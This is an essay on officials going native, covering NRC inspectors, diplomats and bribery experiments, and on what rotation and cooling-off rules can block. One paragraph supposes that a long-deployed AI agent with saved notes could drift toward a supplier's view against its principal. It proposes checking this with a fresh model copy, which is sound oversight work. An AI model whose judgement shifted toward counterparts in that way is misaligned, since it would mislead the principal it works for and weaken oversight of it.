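# Officials going native, and what rotation policies suggest for long-deployed AI agents

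## What does it mean for an official to go native?

Officials are informally said to go native when, after working for a long time among the same outsiders, they come to judge matters from those outsiders' point of view at the expense of their principal, the government or agency on whose behalf they are meant to judge and decide. This can happen to a diplomat who lives for years in one foreign capital, or to a bank examiner, who may spend as long inside one bank. The people these officials deal with every day but do not serve, such as the host government or the bank's managers, are their counterparts. Governments have long worried about officials going native, and one of their usual responses is to move people on after a few years.

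The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant to visit the control room, read the logbooks and watch repairs. Imagine an inspector in her fifth year at a plant. In her first year, when a pump failed a test and the plant's engineers blamed a faulty gauge, she checked the gauge. Now she knows the engineers and they have usually been right, so she copies their explanation into her report without checking. When the NRC's regional office asks why the plant took so long to report the failure, she is annoyed on the plant's behalf and replies that the office doesn't understand how things work there. Nobody has bribed her, and she would sincerely say that she works for the NRC.

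Both habits are on a list of warning signs that the NRC drew up for supervisors in the 1980s. The list is in a manual attached to *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation For Maintaining Objectivity Of Resident Inspectors*, a 1983 report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. Supervisors were to watch for inspectors who relied on "unsubstantiated licensee information" (the licensee is the company that runs the plant) or who reacted to NRC policy "in a protective manner toward the licensee". The manual dismisses an inspector's use of "we" when talking about the plant as trivial.

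### A colonial phrase

Dictionary.com's entry *go native* dates the phrase to about 1900 and connects it with the "often contemptuous view" that British colonists had of indigenous peoples. Wiktionary's *go native* quotes a passage from Rudyard Kipling's novel *Kim* (1901) in which a colonial school "looks down on boys who 'go native all-together'", because its pupils will one day command natives. The phrase was therefore already being applied to future officials. In South Africa it described a white person who took up a Black way of life, and the Dictionary of South African English, in *Native, noun and adjective*, marks it as offensive and derogatory. One of its quotations comes from a 1954 report on the trial of a European woman and an African man under the Immorality Act for living together. The woman's attorney argued that she had "gone native" and no longer counted as a European. The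 prosecutor replied that this did not help her under the Act.

The term's use in anthropology is closer to the modern sense. In *Going Native*, an encyclopedia article mostly about North America, Wall mentions some anthropologists who "lost themselves, wittingly or otherwise" in the cultures they studied. Anthropologists have to get close to people to do their work, but they also have to keep some distance for the work to be useful to readers at home. Diplomats and inspectors are in much the same position. Diplomats also call going native "clientitis" or "localitis", terms that are still disparaging but have no colonial reference.

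This history still affects how people use the phrase. The phrase implies that the home outlook is right and that any movement toward the locals is a loss. An official at headquarters who says a colleague in the field has gone native is calling the colleague wrong without having to show it. So the definition is not much use without a way to tell when the charge is true.

### Bribery, disloyalty and learning

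Bribery is an exchange that both sides know about. In one case close to bribery, an NRC inspector based at a regional office rather than at the plant accepted free tickets to an entertainment event from a utility employee. GAO reported that the agency suspended the inspector for 30 days without pay and barred the inspector from that utility's plant. Going native rarely produces such clear evidence. The NRC manual warned that loss of objectivity is "generally not reflected in a single event" and told supervisors to look for patterns over time.

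Going native also differs from disloyalty. A mole in an embassy has chosen the other side and hides it. The fifth-year inspector has made no such choice. She defends the plant openly in meetings and thinks she is doing her job better than the people in the regional office are doing theirs.

An inspector who sides with the plant against her office might be right, because she may know more about the plant than the office does. Resident inspectors told GAO that they generally needed one to two years at a plant before they felt comfortable there. Some said that after a couple of years, the isolated faults they had noted early on began to form patterns, which led them to deeper problems. The NRC manual let an inspector back the company's preferred solution where "the reality of technical data" supported it. It also defined objectivity as freedom from both partiality and antagonism toward the company,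 so an inspector who finds fault with the plant to prove her independence isn't objective either. NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* repeated that definition in March 2025.

A usable test is whether a colleague with the same facts, but no history at the post, would reach the same judgement. In the pump example, the colleague would have the test result, the gauge's calibration record and a list of the times the engineers' explanations held up. If the colleague would also accept the explanation without checking the gauge, the inspector has learned whom she can trust. If the colleague would check it, something other than the facts is influencing the inspector. Accountants use a similar test. The 2012 edition of IESBA's *Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants*, the international code, has them consider what a "reasonable and informed third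 party" would conclude from the facts available at the time.

The NRC manual relied partly on a cruder measure, agreement with management. Its signs of objectivity include supporting management's final decisions and broadly sharing the regional office's view of how serious an event was. By that measure, an inspector who correctly disagrees with the office about the plant appears to have gone native, while one who has become too friendly with the plant appears objective if the office has too. The colleague test avoids this problem because the colleague doesn't have to agree with the office either. In practice, though, much of what a fifth-year inspector knows is not in any file, so a newcomer may disagree with her only because he knows less.

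### Five routes

An official's outlook can shift toward the counterparts in several ways, and a rule that stops one may do nothing about another.

Reciprocity means that people return favours, even small and proper ones. A plant manager might phone the inspector about a leak before the formal notice goes out, and a few weeks later the inspector might let the manager correct a labelling fault before she writes it up. The NRC's old conduct rules, also attached to the GAO report, forbade inspectors to accept meals, drinks or gifts from the company, except for a TV dinner at the plant during an inspection. Such rules cover favours with a monetary value. The early phone call is hard to forbid because it has no monetary value and is useful to the NRC as well.

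Familiarity, meaning liking and identification, can bias an official who has received no favours. Resident inspectors usually live near the plant, among the people who work there. According to NRC's *Resident Inspector Program* (2022), the agency discourages them from social activities in which plant employees take part and requires them to disclose any earlier relationships with plant staff. The older conduct rules even forbade an evening out with someone from the company when the inspector paid her own way, so they were plainly meant to prevent more than gifts. Congress had worried in 1980 that residents might lose their objectivity through frequent contact with plant personnel (NRC, 1999). An inspector influenced in this way owes nobody anything, but she finds it hard to believe that people she likes have been careless.

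An official can also develop information dependence, which means seeing the world through what the counterparts supply. Most of what an inspector knows about a plant comes from its logs and its engineers, and after some years her sense of what is normal comes from them too. One resident, talking to GAO about inspections for cleanliness, asked how clean is "clean". An inspector who sees only one plant has no other plant to compare it with. Partly for this reason, NRC requires residents to spend at least a week each year inspecting at another site. The colleague test can fail here. If the colleague works from the inspector's file, and the file came from the plant, they will agree and may both be wrong, so the colleague needs facts that somebody gathered independently.

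A fourth route is the role effect, in which the position people take on a question follows from the post they hold. Rufus Miles, an American government administrator, gave the idea its best-known form in the late 1940s: "where you stand depends on where you sit", now called Miles' law. Malis (2021), in *Conflict, Cooperation, and Delegated Diplomacy*, applies the law to ambassadors, whose task is to improve relations with a country and who therefore argue for good relations with it. One of Malis's cases is the quarrel that followed Al Qaeda's bombing of the USS Cole, an American destroyer, off Aden in October 2000. The US ambassador to Yemen, Barbara Bodine, wanted the FBI to send fewer agents with smaller weapons. The FBI's chief investigator, John O'Neill, answered that the job was to investigate a crime, not to conduct diplomacy. Bodine eventually blocked O'Neill from entering the country.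 Miles' law predicts that each would largely have made the other's arguments if they had swapped jobs, so Bodine need not have felt any fondness for the Yemeni government to argue as she did.

The colleague test needs another change for such cases. A newly arrived ambassador with the same facts would probably have agreed with Bodine, so the colleague has to come from outside the job as well as outside the country. Malis also lists rival explanations for diplomats' views. The State Department may attract or select people who already favour cooperation, or the culture of the Foreign Service may instil that preference over a career. Malis suspects a mixture. To the extent that diplomats favoured cooperation before they joined, their postings did not give them that view.

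The last route is the career incentive, the hope of a job with the counterparts. GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019) examines regulatory capture, in which a regulator acts in the interest of the industry it regulates instead of the public's. It lists future job offers as one way banks might sway their examiners. Even without an offer, it is enough for an examiner to know that the bank pays better and that its managers will remember who was difficult. The NRC's conduct rules forbade inspectors to seek or negotiate a job with a company while representing the agency to it, but such rules can't keep an inspector from hoping for one.

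### What rotation and cooling-off rules could block

Rotation moves an official to another post after a set time, whatever the official's performance. If managers moved only the people who had gone native, they would have to detect them and then accuse them. American ambassadors rotate about every three years. In September 2025, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) raised its limit for resident inspectors at one site from seven years to ten (Safford, *Staff Requirements*, 2025). At nuclear fuel facilities, the ten years run from the inspector's arrival, and *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (NRC, 2026) specifies that a promotion at the site does not restart the count.

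A cooling-off rule bars officials, for a set time, from working for those they have supervised or from returning to supervise them. The fuel-facility policy has a similar but stricter rule on returning. Inspectors should not normally go back to the same facility, even after a posting elsewhere, and the restriction has no end date.

In principle the two kinds of rule reach different routes.

| Route | Rotation | Cooling-off rule |
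|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Cuts off the exchange; the successor owes nothing | Delays repayment in the form of a job |
| Familiarity | Ends the daily contact, though new ties form at the next post | Keeps the official from returning to supervise old friends |
| Information dependence | Brings in someone with another site to compare | Little effect |
| Role effect | No effect | No effect |
| Career incentive | Leaves less time to impress any one employer | Delays the reward, so the hope of it weighs less |

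Rotation cannot remove a role effect, because the successor has the same job. If the job of ambassador inclines its holder toward the host country, the third ambassador in nine years will lean the same way as the first. A government that wants a different judgement has to change the job's incentives or have someone in another job review the decision.

Rotation only partly addresses information dependence. A new inspector can compare the plant with another one, so she has some answer to the question about cleanliness. But she reads the same logs as her predecessor and hears from him or her too. The NRC's fuel-facility policy allows about three months of overlap between outgoing and incoming inspectors. In that time the newcomer can learn where the weak valves are, but she can also pick up the view that the plant's engineers are always right about gauges.

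The NRC's changing limit on tour length is little guide to how fast inspectors drift. According to GAO, the agency raised the limit from three years to five in 1981 because it had seen no problem with objectivity and expected that having two or more inspectors at a site would lower the risk. Staff at the NRC (1997) later wrote that the five-year limit "appears to have contributed" to objectivity, which is about the strongest claim the agency has made. In *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, Hanson (2025) gave the difficulty of filling the posts as the reason for the latest increase.

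Some regulators set no limit on how long inspectors can stay at a site. When GAO asked, Canada's regulator had kept two inspectors at each nuclear plant for about 20 years, had never made them move, and had not identified any possible case of lost objectivity. According to NRC, the US Department of Energy sets no limit for its on-site representatives, most of whom stay for their whole career, and has no concerns about their objectivity. This is mildly reassuring, but an agency that seldom checks for lost objectivity is unlikely to find it. GAO called NRC's means of testing for it limited, and the manual counted it as a good sign if an inspector's colleagues had said nothing about it.

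The same worry arises for AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. An agent that starts every task afresh has no history with anyone, but many agents now save notes and reread them in later sessions. An agent that has handled one supplier's invoices for a year may therefore hold a long record of explanations it accepted and exceptions it allowed, much of it in the supplier's own words. Its principal can run the colleague test more literally than the NRC can, by giving a second copy of the same model the same invoices and independently checked facts, but none of the old notes, and comparing the answers.

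## Why should moving people break up an exchange of favours?

Agencies rotate staff partly because a successor owes nothing to the people her predecessor dealt with. Economists explain why this matters with a repeated game, a model in which the same players face the same choice repeatedly. Bribery is the simplest case because the favours have prices, but the reasoning also applies to a plant manager's early phone call and an inspector's patience over a labelling fault.

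An official can cheat the firm that bribed her by keeping the money and deciding the case honestly, and the firm can hardly sue her. She keeps to the bargain because she expects another payment.

Suppose that in each period the firm pays the official an amount b, and she then decides whether to return a favour. The effort and risk of the favour are as bad for her as losing an amount c. The firm pays her again next period if she returns the favour, and never pays her again if she doesn't. She values a payment one period away at d times its face value, where the discount factor d is between 0 and 1, and closer to 1 the more patient she is.

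By cheating she saves c today. By keeping the bargain she gains b − c in every later period, and today that stream is worth d(b − c)/(1 − d). She therefore keeps the bargain if

d(b − c)/(1 − d) ≥ c

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d and cancelling the term −dc, which then appears on both, leaves

d ≥ c/b

Let b = 10, c = 6 and d = 0.9. Cheating saves her 6, while future exchanges are worth 0.9 × 4/0.1 = 36 to her, so she returns the favour.

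Now suppose that her agency moves her with probability q at the end of each period, and that the payments stop when she goes. Each future period then counts for d(1 − q) instead of d, and the condition becomes

d(1 − q) ≥ c/b

In the example, the bargain holds only if 0.9(1 − q) is at least 0.6, so it breaks once q exceeds one third. At q = 1/2, the future payments are worth only about 3.3 to her, less than the 6 she saves by cheating, so a firm that can work this out won't pay her in the first place.

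*Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) models academics who inflate their reviews of each other's conference papers, and it has the same kind of threshold. There too, patience is multiplied by the chance that the relationship survives to the next round. The effort each favour takes also matters. Machine assistance has made a convincing inflated review easy to write, so pairs who could not have kept up the exchange before may now be able to.

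### How often is often enough?

A q of one third means an average stay of three periods, where a period is the time from one favour to the next. If the official and the firm trade favours once a year, the agency has to move people more often than every three years on average to break the bargain. With an average posting of five years (q = 1/5), d(1 − q) is 0.72 and the bargain holds. If they trade favours every month, a five-year posting has almost no effect on the bargain.

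Small favours are harder to stop. If the official gives up 1 instead of 6 by doing the favour, the bargain breaks only when q exceeds eight ninths. An inspector who lets a plant correct a label before she writes it up gives up very little, and the manager's early warning is worth a good deal to her. Rotation therefore works better against large favours, which are closest to outright bribery, than against small exchanges that nobody would call a bribe.

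Agencies usually move officials on a set date rather than at random. In strict theory, a known date does more to break up an exchange of favours than a random one. The official has no reason to return a favour in her last period, so the firm won't do her one then. That removes her reason to return one in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period, back to her first day. Laboratory experiments with students suggest that few people reason that far ahead.

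### When the successor inherits the bargain

The payments may continue after the official leaves. She could explain the arrangement to her successor, and the firm could go on paying whoever holds the post, so it would lose nothing when people move.

If every post comes with such a bargain, the effect of rotation depends on what happens to an official who cheats. If only the firm she cheated cuts her off, the firm at her next post will pay her however she behaves now, so its payments give her no reason to return favours here. The condition stays at d(1 − q) ≥ c/b, and rotation still works. But if firms at her later posts learn that she cheated and also refuse to pay her, cheating loses her all her later payments. The condition then returns to d ≥ c/b, and in the example the bargain holds again, even if the agency moves her every period.

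Rotation is therefore weakest where corruption is shared across an office. If colleagues split the takings, brief newcomers and warn each other about people who won't take part, moving individuals within the group changes little. An ordinary handover can also keep the corruption going, if the outgoing inspector mentions which faults inspectors there don't report.

In theory, even strangers can keep such an exchange going. Shen, Betz and Ortmann (2014), in *Can staff-rotation of verifiers and local regulators improve truthful reporting*, cite work by the economists Kandori and Ellison on contagious punishment, in which anyone who has met a cheat starts cheating too, and the cheating spreads until it reaches the person who began it. Fear of this can keep everybody cooperating, at least in a group small enough for the damage to come back quickly. Since theory allows the exchange either to survive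 or to break down, they conclude that only experiments or field data can settle which happens.

### The German five-year rule

The best-known experiment on the question grew out of a German policy. In June 1998 the federal government issued a directive introducing regular rotation for posts especially exposed to corruption. Its replacement, Bundesministerium des Innern's *Richtlinie der Bundesregierung zur Korruptionsprävention in der Bundesverwaltung* (2004), sets five years as the normal maximum in such posts. An agency that needs to keep someone longer must record its reasons.

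Agencies have applied the rule loosely. *Integrität in der Bundesverwaltung* (Bundesministerium des Innern, für Bau und Heimat, 2021), the interior ministry's report to parliament on 2020, counts 54,442 people in exposed posts in the agencies below the ministries, of whom 13,498 had done the same or similar work for more than five years. Only about half of the agencies had good enough data to answer, so the true figure is probably higher. In the ministries and other top-level bodies, 1,070 of 13,122 people had stayed that long, though many of these bodies could not answer either.

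When an agency can't rotate someone, it is supposed to add other safeguards, such as having a second person check decisions. The agencies below the ministries had documented such safeguards for 9,248 of their 13,498 long-stayers. Involving a second person may also prevent less corruption than it seems. Bühren, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, found more corruption when groups made the decisions than when individuals did, among both bribers and bribe-takers. But deciding as a group is not quite the same as having a colleague check a decision afterwards.

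The same ministry report lists new corruption investigations against 21 of some 540,000 federal employees in 2020. Such figures can't show whether rotation works, because they include only the suspicions that came to light. Abbink (1999) adds in *Staff Rotation* that governments tend to act against bribery after a scandal, when officials are more careful anyway. In a before-and-after comparison, some of the effect of that caution would be mistaken for an effect of rotation, so Abbink tested rotation in a laboratory.

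### Fixed pairs and strangers

Abbink's players, mostly students at the University of Bonn, played either a firm or an official for 30 rounds. In each round the firm could offer the official between 1 and 9 talers, the experiment's currency, and paid a fee of 2 talers if it made an offer. If the official accepted, she received three times the amount, and both players ran a 0.3% risk of being disqualified and losing everything they had earned in the game.

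The official then chose between two decisions. The honest one gave each player 36 talers. The other, the favour, gave the firm 56 and the official 30, and took 3 talers from each of the 16 other people in the session. The favour cost the official 6 talers, as in the worked example. The others lost 48 talers in total, more than the pair could gain between them, which is why Abbink calls the favour inefficient. An offer of 6 talers, followed by the favour, left both players with 48 for the round.

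In one condition, the same firm and official played together in every round. In the other, the computer re-matched them at random each round, and players didn't know who their partner was. Firms in fixed pairs made higher offers, and the officials in those pairs chose the harmful decision three times as often.

| | Fixed pairs | Re-matched every round |
|---|---|---|
| Average bribe offered per round | 2.93 talers | 1.65 talers |
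| Share of rounds with the inefficient decision | 43.3% | 14.3% |
| Rise in the firm's next offer after a favour, compared with after an honest decision | 3.43 talers | 1.20 talers |
| Average earnings per player per round | 29.59 talers | 32.22 talers |

The third row comes closest to the mechanism in the model. Firms in fixed pairs could and did reward an official for a favour by paying more in the next round, whereas a re-matched firm could only reward a stranger. Even when a firm made an offer, officials returned the favour less often if they were playing strangers.

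Re-matching reduced bribery but did not end it. Re-matched officials had nothing to gain by returning a favour, yet they still made the harmful decision in one round in seven. Abbink points to earlier experiments in which people repaid the trust of strangers they would never knowingly meet again, and to the bribery of Olympic officials by cities that would deal with them only once. Rotation removes the self-interested reason for returning a favour, but an official who feels she owes one may still repay it before she leaves.

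The fixed pairs also departed from strict theory, because they bribed even though they knew the game would end after 30 rounds. By the backward reasoning about leaving dates, they should never have started. This is some reason to doubt that a five-year limit deters officials from trading favours merely because they know when they will leave.

The comparison is weaker because participants were not randomly assigned to the two conditions. Abbink ran only the re-matched sessions, with 54 students, and took the 18 fixed pairs from an earlier experiment with Bernd Irlenbusch and Elke Renner. Both experiments used the same software and nearly the same instructions. The gap in inefficient decisions is probably too large for the lack of random assignment to explain it. The journal version, *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* (Abbink, 2004), reaches the same conclusion.

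### Does the firm give up, or the official?

Later experiments also found that rotation reduces corruption, but their results differ on whose behaviour changes. In Abbink's experiment, firms offered less when they faced strangers, while officials rejected offers about as often as before.

Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, found nearly the reverse. They studied officials who had committed themselves to returning the favour when bribed, which removes the temptation to pocket the money and do nothing for it. Under rotation just as many firms offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them and made fewer inefficient decisions. The firms' persistence fits a model in which people make mistakes, and make them more often when they lose less by them. Offering a bribe that the official turns down may be such a mistake.

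*Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) compared subjects from the two countries. In both, officials who had taken a bribe from a stranger were more likely to keep the money without returning the favour than those with a fixed partner. German firms anticipated this and offered fewer and smaller bribes. Rotation had no statistically significant effect on the bribes Chinese firms offered. Bühren discusses norms of trust and reciprocity as an explanation, which is plausible but hard to test with two countries.

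The official's decision matters more to the public than the offer of a bribe. An agency that judged its rotation policy by the number of attempted bribes could conclude that the policy had failed even though decisions had improved. It could also have fewer crooked decisions while some officials were still taking bribes.

### A third player

Many inspections involve more than two parties. In emissions trading, a company needs permits for the emissions it reports, so it gains by under-reporting. A private verifier, often chosen and paid by the company, checks the report, and a government official may then check it too. Shen, Betz, Ortmann and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Truthful Reporting of Polluting Firms by Rotating Inspectors*, turned this arrangement into a bribery game. The firm could under-report and bribe the verifier to confirm the figure. If the official caught them, both were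 excluded for the rest of that part of the game.

The experimenters kept some groups of three together, and in others they rotated the verifier, the official or both. When they rotated both, firms' reports and verifiers' checks were more truthful than in the fixed groups. Rotating only the verifier or only the official had no significant effect, and no form of rotation significantly changed how the officials behaved.

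If that carries over, a government that moves its own inspectors every few years but leaves the company's verifier in place may gain little. But the result for partial rotation is less certain. The experimenters recruited fewer students for those conditions for budget reasons, so they could have missed a moderate effect. Their earlier slides from 2014 did report less successful under-reporting when only the officials rotated.

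### What students can and cannot show

The experiments are good evidence that people return fewer favours when they don't expect to meet again. The effect appeared in several versions of the game, and it was large in Abbink's.

They are much less informative about how long a posting should be. Abbink compared partners who never changed with partners who changed every round, which is close to comparing q = 0 with q = 1. A five-year rule lies in between, and by the arithmetic above it may be closer to no rotation. Unlike real officials, the re-matched students also had no successors to brief, so they could not pass a bargain on. In the field, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2012), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, assigned auditors to Indian factories at random, but they also paid them from a central pool and rechecked their work, so the effect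 of random assignment is hard to isolate.

Real officials also have more at stake than a student's earnings for an afternoon. Abbink's instructions never mentioned bribery and called the players "Player 1" and "Player 2", so players had no public office to disgrace. In the earlier experiment with Irlenbusch and Renner, players bribed about as much when it hurt the other participants as when it hurt no one. Some civil servants would presumably care more about harming others. That could make bribery rarer in a real agency with or without rotation, so it is unclear how much rotation would reduce it further.

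The bigger limitation is that the games test only reciprocity. Abbink's players sat behind curtains and couldn't talk, so they had little chance to become fond of each other. The payoffs were on a printed sheet, so an official did not depend on the firm for the facts. The inspector who copies the engineers' explanation of a failed pump test into her report does so because she believes them, not because she expects a future payment. An experiment on bribes can't show whether moving her to another plant would make her or her successor check the gauge.

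## Do diplomats take the side of the country they are posted to?

Diplomats can become fond of their counterparts, which the players in the bribery experiments had no chance to do. They live in the host country for years, meet its officials constantly and learn much of what they know about it from people there. A government that rotates them to protect their judgement assumes that they lean toward the host country and that they lean further the longer they stay. There is reasonable evidence for the first assumption but much weaker evidence for the second, on which the case for rotation depends.

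### From the Rogers Act to GLOP

The Rogers Act of 1924 first wrote into US law the regular movement of diplomats between missions abroad and headquarters in Washington. According to Malis, three-year terms had become standard by the later twentieth century for both career and politically appointed ambassadors. Other countries also rotate their ambassadors, but few do it as quickly or leave posts vacant for as long between ambassadors.

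Some people credit Henry Kissinger, who became secretary of state in 1973, with introducing regular rotation. In the Washington Examiner's *Kissinger's legacy in the Foreign Service* (2023), Michael Rubin of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, writes that diplomats used to spend years or even a decade in one country, and that Kissinger introduced postings of two or three years to combat localitis. But the Rogers Act came half a century earlier, so that can't be the whole story. Kissinger's State Department did push to move officers out of their region altogether. Without such moves, an officer could go from Cairo to Amman to Damascus and never have to look at the Middle East from outside.

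Department papers from autumn 1974 show the policy under way. In *Improvement of the Foreign Service*, Davis, the Director General of the Foreign Service, told Kissinger that "the program of transfers out of area" was broadening the service's outlook, though some officers still resisted leaving familiar surroundings. Davis thought a diplomat accused of clientism (another word for clientitis) was sometimes guilty, but "at other times he has been reporting unwelcome realities". Davis also proposed training senior officers on cases in which local priorities or bureaucratic pressure from Washington might sway their judgement. Kissinger approved the plan.

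Some officers thought their superiors used the charge of clientism to avoid listening to them. *Leaks and the Lack of Consensus*, which Smith, Quinn and Vogelgesang sent to Kissinger that October on behalf of the department's Open Forum Panel, a channel for dissenting views, argued that diplomats often disagreed with policy because they had a different idea of what served the United States as a whole, for instance on human rights. Superiors dismissed this as special pleading for one country, it argued. The panel was not united, since Quinn had no part in the drafting and disowned that passage.

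In a speech to the diplomats' professional association that November, Kissinger asked for "cold-blooded" analysis instead of "sentimental proclivities" and said that officials should carry out the national interest, whatever their personal preferences (*Remarks of the Honorable Henry A. Kissinger*, 1974). He also said that the service should encourage dissent, provided it stayed internal. He did not mention localitis or rotation.

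Diplomats remember the transfers as GLOP, usually expanded as the Global Outlook Program. A critical column in The Foreign Service Journal (2006), which calls it "Global Outlook and Programming", says it was meant to move everyone infected with localitis, or what others might call expertise, to a new region. By the column's account, many of the department's Arabists left for better-paid work because they didn't want to spend a couple of tours elsewhere, and the department lost much of its knowledge of the Middle East. The column gives no figures, and it uses GLOP to warn against Secretary Condoleezza Rice's plans 30 years later. In an oral history collected by ADST, an association that interviews retired American diplomats, an officer who had been working on NATO affairs, including nuclear planning, was sent to Beirut under GLOP. The officer took a six-month economics course and became the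 embassy's economic officer shortly before the Lebanese civil war.

An officer like that arrives with no attachments to the region but also little independent knowledge of it. Rubin's column in the Washington Examiner argues that diplomats on short postings may rely too much on local contacts whom each officer passes on to the next. Rotation can therefore leave diplomats less familiar with a region and more dependent on local contacts for information about it. An Arabist in a third posting has at least heard other people's accounts to compare with the host government's.

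### Three-year terms as a natural experiment

Malis asked whether having an ambassador in place affects relations between two countries. Malis argues that ambassadors want good relations with the host country more than anyone else involved in American policy, and have enough influence to get some of what they want. When an ambassador leaves, a deputy usually runs the embassy until the successor arrives, and the median gap is about 100 days. The deputy has the ambassador's full legal powers, but temporary heads of government offices tend to avoid controversial decisions and have less influence with the White House and other agencies. If ambassadors matter, relations should get worse around a turnover.

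To test this, Malis collected the arrival and departure dates of American ambassadors in every country with which the United States had normal diplomatic relations. A turnover year is one in which no single ambassador held the post from January to December. Malis looked at two outcomes. The first is the value of US exports to the country from 1960 to 2014. The second, with data ending in 2010, is the start of a militarized dispute, in which either country threatens, displays or uses force against the other, short of war. Disputes began in 51 of 2,687 turnover years (1.9%) and in 35 of 3,592 other years (1.0%).

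This gap alone is weak evidence that turnover does harm, because a president may withdraw an ambassador when a quarrel is getting worse, in which case the quarrel caused the vacancy. The gap could also understate the harm, since a president who expects trouble may keep an experienced ambassador past the usual date.

The three-year term offers a way around both problems. An ambassador who arrived in year t − 3 is likely to leave in year t, and whoever chose the arrival date could hardly have known how relations would stand three years later. Malis therefore used only the part of turnover that earlier arrivals predict. In its simplest form, the calculation is

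effect of a turnover = (change in the outcome in year t that follows an arrival in year t − 3) ÷ (change in the chance of a turnover in year t that follows the same arrival)

An arrival in year t − 3 raised the chance of a turnover in year t by about 25 percentage points. The published estimates imply that it also raised the chance of a dispute in year t by about half a percentage point. Since each arrival produced only about a quarter of an extra turnover, the estimated effect of one turnover is about four times as large, at 2.2 points. The calculation adjusts for lasting differences between countries, events that affected all countries in a given year, earlier vacancies at the post, and factors such as alliances and military strength.

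| Estimated effect of a turnover | Ordinary regression | Using the rotation schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a militarized dispute begins that year | +0.9 percentage points | +2.2 percentage points |
| US exports to the country that year | −2.3% | −10% |

Both estimates in the last column are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for disputes runs from just above zero to about 4.4 points, and the interval for exports runs from a fall of about 2% to a fall of about 17%. Disputes are also rare, and the analysis includes only 86 of them. So the study is better evidence that turnovers do harm than of how much harm they do.

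### Partiality or competence?

These results fit the idea that ambassadors favour good relations, but they don't show that ambassadors put good relations ahead of their own government's interests. American law makes promoting US exports one of an ambassador's principal duties, so if exports fall when the ambassador leaves, the most likely reason is that the ambassador had been promoting them.

One of Malis's cases shows how hard it can be to tell whether an ambassador is indulging the host country or serving his own. When John Wolf became American ambassador to Malaysia in 1992, the two countries were quarrelling over a Malaysian plan for an East Asian economic group. The plan had infuriated the American secretary of state, James Baker. Wolf took it off the agenda and concentrated on persuading Malaysia to buy American fighter aircraft instead of Russian ones. He arranged a visit to an aircraft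 carrier for the defence minister and coached the manufacturer on fitting its bid to the prime minister's industrial plans. Within a year of the campaign's start, Malaysia had agreed to buy $750 million worth of aircraft. An official in Washington who saw only that Wolf had taken the economic group off the agenda might well have concluded that he had localitis.

Turnovers of career ambassadors seem to drive the overall results. Career diplomats ran about 63% of embassies at any one time and political appointees about 26%, and Malis found less evidence of an effect when political appointees left. Perhaps career diplomats care more about good relations, because the Foreign Service attracts such people or makes them that way. They may also be better at the work, so that an embassy loses more when they leave. The two explanations have different implications for rotation, but Malis's finding fits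 both. Miles' law explains the difference less well, because if the post alone determined an ambassador's views, political appointees should have much the same views as career diplomats.

*Diplomatic Capacity and International Cooperation* (Malis and Thrall, 2025) uses staffing records for American embassies and more than 5,000 agreements that the United States signed with individual countries between 1989 and 2016 to study what embassies do when the president is busy. Malis and Thrall reasoned that a president seeking re-election has less time to supervise diplomats. In those periods, embassies with one standard deviation more officers had a signing rate about 18 percentage points higher. A typical country signed about 0.52 agreements every half-year. Embassies with specialists in a subject also pursued more cooperation on that subject.

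A president might want agreements to show voters, or might rush to complete them in case the next president would not. Malis and Thrall ran further tests to separate these explanations from their own, and favour the view that embassies were using their freedom. If they are right, diplomats want more cooperation than their superiors would choose. This is closer to evidence of a difference in outlook than a fall in exports is. But it doesn't replicate the turnover study, because it measures neither turnovers nor disputes. It also doesn't show whether the extra agreements were bad for the United States or just too minor for the White House to pursue.

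Diplomats also have career reasons to want such agreements. Constance Freeman, a former economic officer in India, recalled that working on a tax treaty eventually got her promoted. Here the home government rewards closeness to the host. According to Malis and Thrall, ambitious diplomats sometimes fail to report developments that could damage the relationship. Moving them to another country doesn't solve this, because they will have the same reasons to seek agreements and report good news at the next embassy.

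### Does the leaning grow with time at post?

The turnover study can't answer this, although it contains the dates of every ambassador's posting. It compares years in which an ambassador stayed throughout with years in which one left, a deputy took over or a successor arrived. A turnover year may therefore include the last months of an ambassador who has served three years and the first months of a successor. If the departing ambassador had drifted toward the host country and the successor had not, the comparison would mix the two.

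The method works only if time at post has little effect of its own. Countries where an ambassador arrived three years ago differ from the others both in how likely a turnover is and in how long an ambassador who is still there has served. If ambassadors steadily became more protective of their hosts, and this affected disputes or exports, the calculation would wrongly count some of that effect as an effect of turnover.

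Other evidence does suggest that living in a country matters. Malis and Thrall cite research by the political scientist David Lindsey (2024), who found that American diplomats posted in a country approved visa applications from its citizens considerably more readily than visa officers who lived elsewhere. Both groups were deciding visa applications, so a difference in tasks is a less likely explanation here than for ambassadors and FBI agents. But officers living in the country may also know better which applicants will return home, and leniency based on that knowledge would be good judgement. Lindsey compared officers by where they lived, so his finding doesn't show whether an officer becomes more lenient between the first year and the third.

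Robert Goldberg, who served in New Delhi, recalled that the American ambassadors to India and Pakistan sent Washington very different accounts of South Asia and argued as if each had a stake in demolishing the other's. They worked for the same government, so at least one of them was probably giving it a distorted picture. Ernestine Heck, another diplomat posted to New Delhi, said that people who had "served in Pakistan very often" saw things the Pakistani way. Rotation policies rest on the same idea, that exposure to a country shifts an officer's views, but officers who like Pakistan may be the ones who ask to go back.

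Governments may also deliberately choose diplomats who are sympathetic to the host country. Malis and Thrall mention another argument of Lindsey's, that such diplomats make honest communication easier. An ambassador chosen for this reason would lean toward the host from the first day, and so would a successor chosen the same way.

To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to follow the same diplomats through a posting. They could compare an ambassador's policy recommendations in the first, second and third years with those of an official in Washington handling the same country, since a real change in the country would affect both. They would also need to allow for the possibility that the diplomats happiest at a post stay longest. Neither the turnover study nor the work on agreements does anything like this. Malis and Thrall cite a study by Arias (2025) that uses ambassadors'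 tenure, but they place it among studies of how representation affects relations between states, rather than how time abroad affects the representative.

### Rotation and recall

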